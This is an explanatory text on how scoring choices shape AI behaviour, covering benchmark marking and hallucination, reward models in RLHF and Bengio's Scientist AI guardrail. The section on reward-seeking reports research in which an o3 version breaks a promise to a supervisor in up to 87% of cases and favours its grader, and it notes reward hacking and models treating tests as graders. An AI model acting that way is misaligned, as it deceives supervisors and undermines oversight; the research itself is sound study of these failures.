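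HHS still enforces Section 1557. In September, HHS (2026) announced that it had found violations of Section 1557 and Title VI in admissions at Duke's medical school. But Section 1557 defines racial discrimination by reference to Title VI and relies on its enforcement procedures, so a hospital using a cost score now has a stronger argument that an unintended racial gap isn't illegal discrimination, even if the wording on decision support tools stays the same. That argument would be less useful to a hospital whose equation has a race coefficient, because the equation explicitly treats patients differently by race.

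## Language models graded on correct answers

The developer of the health programme score chose a target that left out part of what mattered. Developers of language models, the AI systems that write answers to questions, often do something similar when they test them. They compare models on *benchmarks*, sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. Most schemes give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore averages 0.05 points by guessing and nothing by declining, even if the question is about a drug dose and someone will act on the answer.

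In the threshold formula, this scheme sets the harm of a wrong answer to zero, so the threshold for answering is also zero. If a clinic judged its doctors this way, it would count the sick patients they treated and ignore the healthy patients they treated, so the doctors would score best by treating everyone.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of marking helps explain why models still produce *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

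### How training on text produces errors

Developers first *pretrain* a model by adjusting it until it gives high probabilities to the text in a very large collection. This teaches the model to predict what people write, which isn't always true. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should be expected to make some false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true.

Their proof compares writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and false ones, given an equal mix of both. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. The errors a model makes in writing are then related to the errors it makes in sorting:

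writing error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements / number of false statements) − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the cut-off and the share of the model's own writing that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The middle term is also small for a subject like birthdays, where each person has 364 possible false dates. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore write false ones fairly often.

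Birthdays are hard to predict because they follow no pattern. Einstein's appears in many documents, but another person's may appear only in an obituary. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a standard estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of the birthdays in it appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A finished product could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know" or by answering only from a reliable database. Pretraining doesn't produce a model that always replies "I don't know", because such a model would be very bad at predicting text.

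### Why guessing survives further training

Developers train a pretrained model further to make it more useful, which includes reducing its false statements. Kalai and colleagues think benchmarks work against that reduction. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains some false statements.

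If two models encode the same facts, but one declines to answer when its confidence is low and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on nearly all of these benchmarks. Adding a hallucination test will do little to reduce the incentive to guess if developers still compete on the other benchmarks. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive either, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

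When wrong answers lose no marks, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer. The paper doesn't train models under different marking schemes, so it is less clear how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks.

### A stated confidence target

The proposed remedy is to add a sentence to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is

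*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Putting both terms over 1 − *t* gives

[*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*] / (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the target.

The confidence target *t* plays the same role as the treatment threshold. The benefit *B* of a right answer is 1 and the harm *H* of a wrong one is *t*/(1 − *t*), so *H*/(*H* + *B*) equals *t*. The average score per question equals net benefit, with right answers counted as true positives and wrong answers as false positives.

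The table shows the average score for answering at three targets.

| Target *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% chance of being right | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at any confidence above 67%.)

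Earlier versions of the American SAT penalised wrong answers, as have several Indian entrance exams. AI researchers have used such penalties too, but Kalai and colleagues would state the target in the instructions and add it to the main benchmarks, such as the software test SWE-bench, instead of creating more specialised ones.

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, already penalises wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models have to answer from memory and are told that declining is better than being wrong. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, which corresponds to a target of 0.5.

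The test also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. It shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined or given a partial answer.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%.

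Scores have since risen a great deal. In October 2026 the firm released version 1.1 of the test, which drops questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table below combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm didn't publish every figure, but the missing ones can be calculated from the others, to within rounding error. The last two columns show what the net score would be with the penalties for higher targets.

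| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score (*t* = 0.5) | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy. It guesses wrongly instead of abstaining on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, but there are few such questions, so it also has the highest net score. OpenAI's newest models guess about as often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second to Fable 5.2 on accuracy, and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

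The ranking below first place depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Opus 5.5's accuracy is 7 points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's, but its net score is 6 points lower because it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The earlier version of the test gave a similar result in September. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon was 13 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra (50% against 63%) but had almost the same net score (42 against 43).

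Opus 5.5 is better than Carbon for someone whose threshold is below about 36%, such as a person collecting leads to check later. Above that, Carbon is better. At a target of 0.75, Carbon and Fable 5.2 are too close to rank. At 0.9, Argon does best, although it has the fewest correct answers of the four.

These comparisons assume that the models' answers stay fixed. If the instructions included the 9-point penalty for a wrong answer, a model might decline to answer more often, and Fable 5.2 could then score much higher than −29. This is a good reason to put the target in the instructions, as the proposal recommends.

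OpenAI's results show that a developer can greatly reduce guessing while most benchmarks still reward it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate on the earlier version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement hasn't been steady, though. On the revised test, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's 50%.

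### A penalty that can punish a right answer

Artificial Analysis also combines nine tests into an overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate, instead of using the test's net score.

Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and it declines or only partly answers the other 9. Suppose it answered one of those 9 correctly. Its accuracy would rise by 1 point, which would add 0.10 to the index. But its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, would rise from 57% (12 of 21) to 60% (12 of 20), which would subtract 0.14. The index would fall by about 0.04 even though the model had made no new mistakes. The net score would rise by 1 point.

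Four of the other eight tests in the index, with 45% of the total weight, only count how often a model passes. However, some newer tests allow for uncertainty. Artificial Analysis's separate index for models that make decisions includes a multiple-choice test with an option to decline.

### Can one model follow any target?

No single target suits everyone. Someone trying to remember a film's name may accept an answer that is probably right, while a nurse checking a dose needs to be almost certain. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm in each use, but consider this impractical because the harm varies so much. If each question includes its target, one model could in principle serve both users, provided it changes its behaviour when the target changes.

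Early attempts to train a model to do this failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to GRPO, a common training method. The model attempts each question several times. GRPO subtracts the average score from each attempt's score, divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores, and reinforces the attempts that scored above average.

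Dividing by the standard deviation can remove the target's effect on training. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly four times and declines four times. With a target of 0.5, the scores are −1 and 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted scores are −1 and +1. With a target of 0.9, the scores are −9 and 0, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted scores are again −1 and +1 and the model gets the same training signal. The size of the penalty affects that signal only if the attempts include a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, which the researchers found was rare.

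He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down both the rewards and the penalties at high targets, so that the large penalties there would not dominate training. By the end, a right answer earned 1 − *t* and a wrong one lost *t*. The ratio of reward to penalty stayed the same, so answering still has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is above *t*.

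They trained two small models on 30,000 questions, half mathematical and half factual, and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the accuracy target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model declined more questions, from about 19% to about 49%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81% on average, still below the 90% target.

The larger model came much closer when the researchers pooled all the questions, missing its targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. But it missed them by 37 points on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions. It got 8.3% of those questions right when it had to answer every one, and that shortfall implies that only about 9% of its answers were right when it could decline. It had learned to decline more often, but not to identify the questions it would get wrong.

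Alternatively, the model can report its confidence and ordinary software can apply the threshold. He and colleagues compared their larger model with one trained to report confidence and found similar error rates when both answered the same share of questions, though their model could be more cautious when a user wanted very few errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also compares penalty-based training with a confidence filter, with targets not used in training. Reporting confidence keeps the probability separate from the threshold, so users can see both and change the threshold themselves.

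### Misjudged confidence

Both approaches depend on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. At a target of 0.75, its confidence implies that it should answer and gain an average of 0.2 points per question, but it actually loses an average of 0.6. A penalty gives developers a reason to correct this overconfidence, but adding one to the instructions doesn't correct it.

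Further training can make the problem worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, an older model, on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers.

A model may also give its confidence too little weight. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B, when given no confidence threshold, was more likely to answer than decline until its confidence fell below about 39%. It behaved as if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.6 times the reward for a right one. When the researchers stated a threshold, raising it by 1 percentage point affected the model's choice as much as lowering the model's confidence by about 1.5 points. A developer would need to measure how each model weighs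 its confidence against a stated threshold before relying on one.

### The cost of declining

A marking scheme that gives "I don't know" zero points treats declining to answer as harmless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the most obvious weakness of this in their own test. A model that declined every question would have been useless, but its score of 0 would have placed it fourth out of 36 models at launch. Today's leaders score far above zero, so declining every question would no longer do well on the net score, though it would still get a perfect hallucination rate.

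The cost of declining depends on what the person would do next. Someone who can look up the answer loses a minute, but someone with no other source may have to make a worse decision. If the user loses *r* points when the model declines, and a wrong answer costs λ points, answering is worthwhile when

*p* − (1 − *p*)λ > −*r*, or *p* > (λ − *r*) / (1 + λ).

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3 points and declining does no harm, the threshold for answering is 75%, as before. If declining does harm equal to half a point, the threshold falls to 62.5%. A developer who ignores this harm will make the model too cautious for people who have nowhere else to ask.

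## Reward models used to train language models

A penalty for wrong answers works only when someone can mark an answer right or wrong. Some requests have no such answer, as when a person wants a kind reply after a presentation went badly. For these requests, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the choice. They then use the reward model's scores to train the language model. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

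Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that it ranks as people did. But they use it to train a language model to produce outputs that score highly. A reward model can rank most comparisons correctly and still change the language model for the worse, or hardly change it at all.

### From comparisons to training

The process starts with a language model that can already write reasonable answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way.

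The reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula for turning these numbers into a predicted choice, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(*y*<sub>1</sub> preferred to *y*<sub>2</sub>) = e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> / (e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>).

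Only the difference between the scores matters. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the preferred one, and an answer that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = log(1 + e<sup>*r*(*x*, rejected) − *r*(*x*, chosen)</sup>).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The average loss is lowest when the predicted share of people who prefer an answer matches the actual share.

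In the next stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises

average *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the penalty for moving. Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the language model writes *N* answers and the user gets the one with the highest score.

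### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly except for one in every 1,000, which contains a trick that gets the highest score even though people would consider it the worst answer. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the model's accuracy is about 99.8%. But someone who generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score will get the trick 63% of the time, because choosing the top score favors rare, extreme answers that barely affect average accuracy.

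Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023, first released in 2022). Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the necessary scale, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimised against these imperfect copies. At first the gold-standard score rose along with the copies' scores, but with enough optimisation it stalled or fell. They found that the KL penalty raised the copy's score at a given distance from the starting model but produced no measurable gain in the gold-standard score.

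An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause this decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-N sampling picks the best one. The harm depends on whether the errors favour bad answers that optimisation can find.

### Accurate reward models that teach badly

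Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified a different problem that affects even reward models with no ranking errors. Accuracy, like the C statistic in the lung studies, depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are.

Suppose a language model writes three answers whose true quality is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A reward model that scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 is perfectly accurate, because it ranks every pair correctly, but it gives the training algorithm almost no signal favouring the best answer. A second reward model that scores them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 ranks one of the three pairs wrongly but scores the best answer far above the others.

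The researchers measure this separation by *reward variance*, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two random answers from the language model. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that, for any starting model, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes improvement arbitrarily slow, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but produces fast improvement. The inaccurate one works by giving a single good answer a much higher score than any other. This second proof assumes a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

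Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance but also amplify the noise in training. In preliminary experiments, it didn't change the pattern.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing high-quality reward model as the true measure of quality and trained five others on its choices. Some learned mainly from the language model's own answers and others mainly from answers in a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate but unhelpful version of the true measure by squeezing its scores together. The table shows some of these reward models, all adjusted to a common scale.

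| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on a half-and-half mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True measure | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True measure, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

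The squeezed version improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true measure. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers.

The negative correlation comes from only a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate and unhelpful, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The imperfect reward models also lost their advantage with longer training, as their gains in true quality levelled off sooner and could reverse. The early advantage still matters in practice because developers often stop training after a few passes, partly to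 avoid that reversal.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest rise in that model's own score but not the largest rise in true quality, because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

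### Do benchmarks predict the trained model?

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness depends on how developers use the model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers, and the models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. They then used 17 reward models to train language models. The low scorers did worse, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well, provided they came from the same family as the language model and had been trained on similar prompts. Some of the highest scorers came from a different family and often failed to improve the language model. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training.

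*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on three benchmarks. When each was used to train a language model, the reward rose steadily in both cases, but one language model kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

The reward model that caused the collapse more often gave bad reasons for correct choices. For example, a reward model correctly chooses a sympathetic reply to the person whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A language model trained on such scores may learn to write lists instead of sympathetic replies. The reward models' accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained models' performance, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for a stricter score that also required a sound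 reason. Those figures come from a small set of reward models, several of which the researchers had trained themselves, so the stricter score may do less well elsewhere.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, with 13 reward models and four language models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. One reason is that some errors help. If a language model often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones, an accurate reward model gives the mediocre ones a decent score. Training can then make them so common that the excellent answers almost disappear. A reward model that wrongly gives mediocre answers a low score avoids this.

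Shang and colleagues saw the same effect when they asked a model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could teach the model to follow only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it to follow both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work.

Better benchmarks may narrow the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly than those of other benchmarks with both best-of-N results and the performance of trained models. But the studies so far support using a benchmark to rule out poor reward models, not to choose the best one for training.

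### One score for people who disagree

All these studies assume that answers have a true quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions this, because if people only ever compare answers, a true numerical score may not exist. The problem is most serious when people want different things.

Suppose raters compare three replies to the fourteen-year-old boy asking about growth hormone. The table shows how much each group values each reply.

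| Reply | Group 1 (60% of raters) | Group 2 (40% of raters) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends treatment | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Explains both sides | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Advises against treatment | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The best-fitting reward model gives the first reply the highest score. It predicts 60% of individual choices correctly, the most any single ranking can achieve here. Training on it pushes the language model to recommend treatment to everyone, including the 40% who consider that the worst reply. If the groups were the same size, every comparison would split evenly and the best-fitting scores would all be equal, even though nobody thinks the replies are equally good. The rewards would then have zero variance and provide no training signal.

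Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. If a reply helps 60% of people by 1 unit each and harms the other 40% by 9 units each, it does an average harm of 3 units but still wins 60% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard reward modelling implicitly combines people's preferences by a voting rule called Borda count, which gives an option points for each rival that a voter ranks below it. The result can differ greatly from choosing the option with the highest average utility.

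*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes how merging raters' choices into one label makes training reward a decisive answer equally whether the raters nearly all agreed or were closely divided.

### Three letters about the same boy

Yu and colleagues gave the boy's case to OpenAI's GPT-4 in three separate sessions. In one, they told it to act as his hormone specialist and ask the insurer for approval, and it wrote a letter that strongly recommended treatment. In another, they told it to act as the insurer's representative, and it wrote a refusal. In the third, they told it to act as his parents and discourage him, and it wrote an affectionate letter about the health risks and his other strengths.

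The first two letters used the same evidence to support opposite conclusions. The boy's bones were as mature as those of an average fifteen-year-old. The doctor cited this as a reason to start soon, before he stopped growing, while the insurer cited it as a sign that he was growing normally. Both letters also cited clinical guidelines in support.

Raters might judge all three letters excellent for their purpose, so predicting which letter people prefer can't settle whether the boy should have treatment. GPT-4 was following instructions, so the letters don't show that it would give inconsistent advice to someone who asked a neutral question. When nobody specifies whose interests to serve, the model still gives a default recommendation, which reflects its training data and the preferences of the people who rated its answers.

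### Models that follow the grader

Training can also make a language model's behaviour depend on what it has learned about how its outputs are scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. The *grader* is whatever scores the outputs, such as a reward model or a set of software tests. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what they intend, so reward-seeking is hard to detect.

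To create a conflict between the preferences of a grader and those of OpenAI's leadership, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents each. One set of documents said the grader preferred one coding style and the leadership preferred another, and the second set reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behaved. The researchers counted it as siding with the grader if each copy then tended to use the style its own documents linked to the grader.

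Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed much less across versions when documents about preferences set these other parties against one another, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to such documents in general.

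Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
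| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was exposed to the documents, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty. Documents about a grader that favors honesty made it keep its promise nine times out of ten, while documents about leaders who favor honesty had little effect.

This is good evidence that training can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from one run and mostly from short coding tasks. It doesn't show how the released o3, which had further training, would behave. The method has also given at least one misleading result. When the researchers trained a different model to please users, it still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training of a model that had favoured the grader to begin with.

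### What developers can do

Collecting more comparisons helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far the language model may move from its starting point, measured by KL. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%, and only if *K* rises too. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons. But a single large reward model made all the choices in those experiments, so they don't show what happens when raters disagree. The kind of data may matter more than the amount. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, learning from the language model's own answers instead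 of the dataset's doubled the reward variance.

Using several reward models can help with errors and disagreement. Averaging them makes it harder for one model's mistake to dominate, though *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that such combinations still leave some exploitable blind spots. To handle disagreement, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes training a separate reward model for each group and then maximising the score of the worst-off group. In the growth-hormone example, this would favour the reply that explains both sides, because its lowest score is 5, while the lowest score of each other reply is 0. Protecting the minority in this way is a value judgment, and Group 1 could object that it gives up 5 points to satisfy a smaller group. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers have not yet applied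 such methods to widely available models.

Written principles can make these judgments explicit. For example, a developer could state that a medical assistant should put the patient's interests before the insurer's and explain both sides when experts disagree. Anyone could then inspect the rule, as they can a stated utility. Written reasons can also improve the reward model. Lai and colleagues trained their reward model by rewarding it only when both its choice and its reasons matched a reference judgment. The resulting language model averaged 61.7 on their tests, compared with 59.4 when they rewarded correct choices alone.

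But writing a principle down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, so the grader also has to reward following it. In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 had learned from the documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but it still broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task.

Developers therefore also need to test the trained language model directly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fresh human judgments, prompts designed to cause failures, safety tests and calibration checks. These can reveal that a model has learned to write long lists instead of good answers. They are less reliable for a reward-seeking model, which may behave well because it treats the test as another grader. Højmark and colleagues want companies to check for reward-seeking throughout training, when developers can still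 correct the grader. A sudden rise could be a sign that it is rewarding something they didn't intend.

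## AI systems built only to predict

Training on a reward model puts people's preferences inside the system that acts on them, and may leave a language model pursuing whatever its grader rewards. An alternative is to train a powerful AI system only to predict accurately, and to leave people to decide what to do with the predictions. The most developed proposal of this kind is *Scientist AI*, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, put forward as a safer alternative to AI agents that plan and act by themselves. Its lead author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, started the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

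### Prediction without goals

The 2025 proposal combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Scientists could use it to speed up their research, including research on building more capable AI safely. It could also serve as a *guardrail* for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of various harms and allow or block the action according to what Bengio and colleagues call "our risk tolerances".

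A formal version followed in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It works in three stages:

- **Preparing the data.** Software labels measurements, computed results and proven statements as facts. It turns almost everything else into a record that a certain person made a certain claim on a certain date.
- **Training.** A model called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given the data and some broad starting assumptions. When someone claims something, the Predictor must estimate separately whether the claim is true, so that it doesn't simply learn to repeat what people say.
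- **Use.** Ordinary software, called the scaffold, puts questions to the Predictor and decides whether to release its answers. It withholds an answer, or blocks an action, if the Predictor's own estimate of the resulting harm is too high.

Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, but it rewards a language model trained on human ratings for its effect on the rater, which can teach the model to flatter. The Predictor can still forecast how a liar or a power-seeking agent would behave without behaving that way itself.

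The 2026 paper also offers a safety theorem. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Randomly initialised Predictors can be grouped by error, which is how far they are from the ideal probabilities. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

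The algebra is simple, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. To seriously harm 100 users of a mental-health chatbot, for instance, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this only as an illustration, and real errors are often not independent. A Predictor that had missed one warning sign of a mental-health crisis could misjudge thousands of messages for the same reason. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* in practice, and testing can show that *R* is too large but can't certify that it is small. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

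### A 1% threshold and a 0.1% threshold

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose the agent runs a hospital's computers, the patch would fix a security flaw, and the Predictor estimates a 0.4% chance that installing it will take patients' records offline for a day. The guardrail would let the agent install the patch if the threshold were 1%, but would block it if the threshold were 0.1%.

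Both hospitals have the same prediction, which may be perfectly accurate, but they weigh an outage against a fixed flaw differently. By the same arithmetic as for a treatment threshold, a hospital with a 1% limit treats an outage as 99 times as bad as a successful patch is good, and a hospital with a 0.1% limit treats it as 999 times as bad. Over 1,000 similar patches, the first hospital can expect about four outages, while the second will have none from patches but will leave 1,000 flaws unfixed.

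Those flaws carry a risk too. Suppose there is a 2% chance that attackers will exploit this one to take the records offline, and the patch would prevent that. If the hospital defines the harm as "a patch causes an outage", installing the patch raises the risk from zero to 0.4%. If the harm is "records go offline for any reason", installing it lowers the risk from 2% to 0.4%, so a guardrail that compares acting with doing nothing would allow it at either threshold. The 2026 design makes that comparison but assumes that withholding is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs separate analysis where doing nothing is risky.

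### Value judgments outside the Predictor

Bengio and colleagues call the definition of harm a "normative decision" that people should make. The Predictor can't make it for them, because it is designed to record a sentence such as "torture is wrong" as something a person said. It could forecast how most people would judge an action, but its designers don't promise that it would converge on moral truth. They also concede that a definition of harm robust enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the problem of aligning AI. They think an imperfect definition is enough here, because it affects only the guardrail and training never optimises for it.

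Setting a threshold also requires choosing a scale. The hospital's rule limited the probability of harm, while the 2026 design limits the increase in its log-odds, and so how much an action can multiply the odds. If the guardrail blocked any action that at least doubled the odds of harm, it would block one that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.3% but allow one that raises it from 20% to 30%, although the second adds 50 times as much risk.

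Small risks also add up. If an agent takes 100 actions that each have an independent 0.09% chance of causing harm, every action falls below a 0.1% threshold, but the chance of at least one harm is 8.6%. The design therefore has a second threshold for the total risk. The suggested approach is to divide a fixed risk budget among the individual decisions, so someone must decide which uses of the system get most of it.

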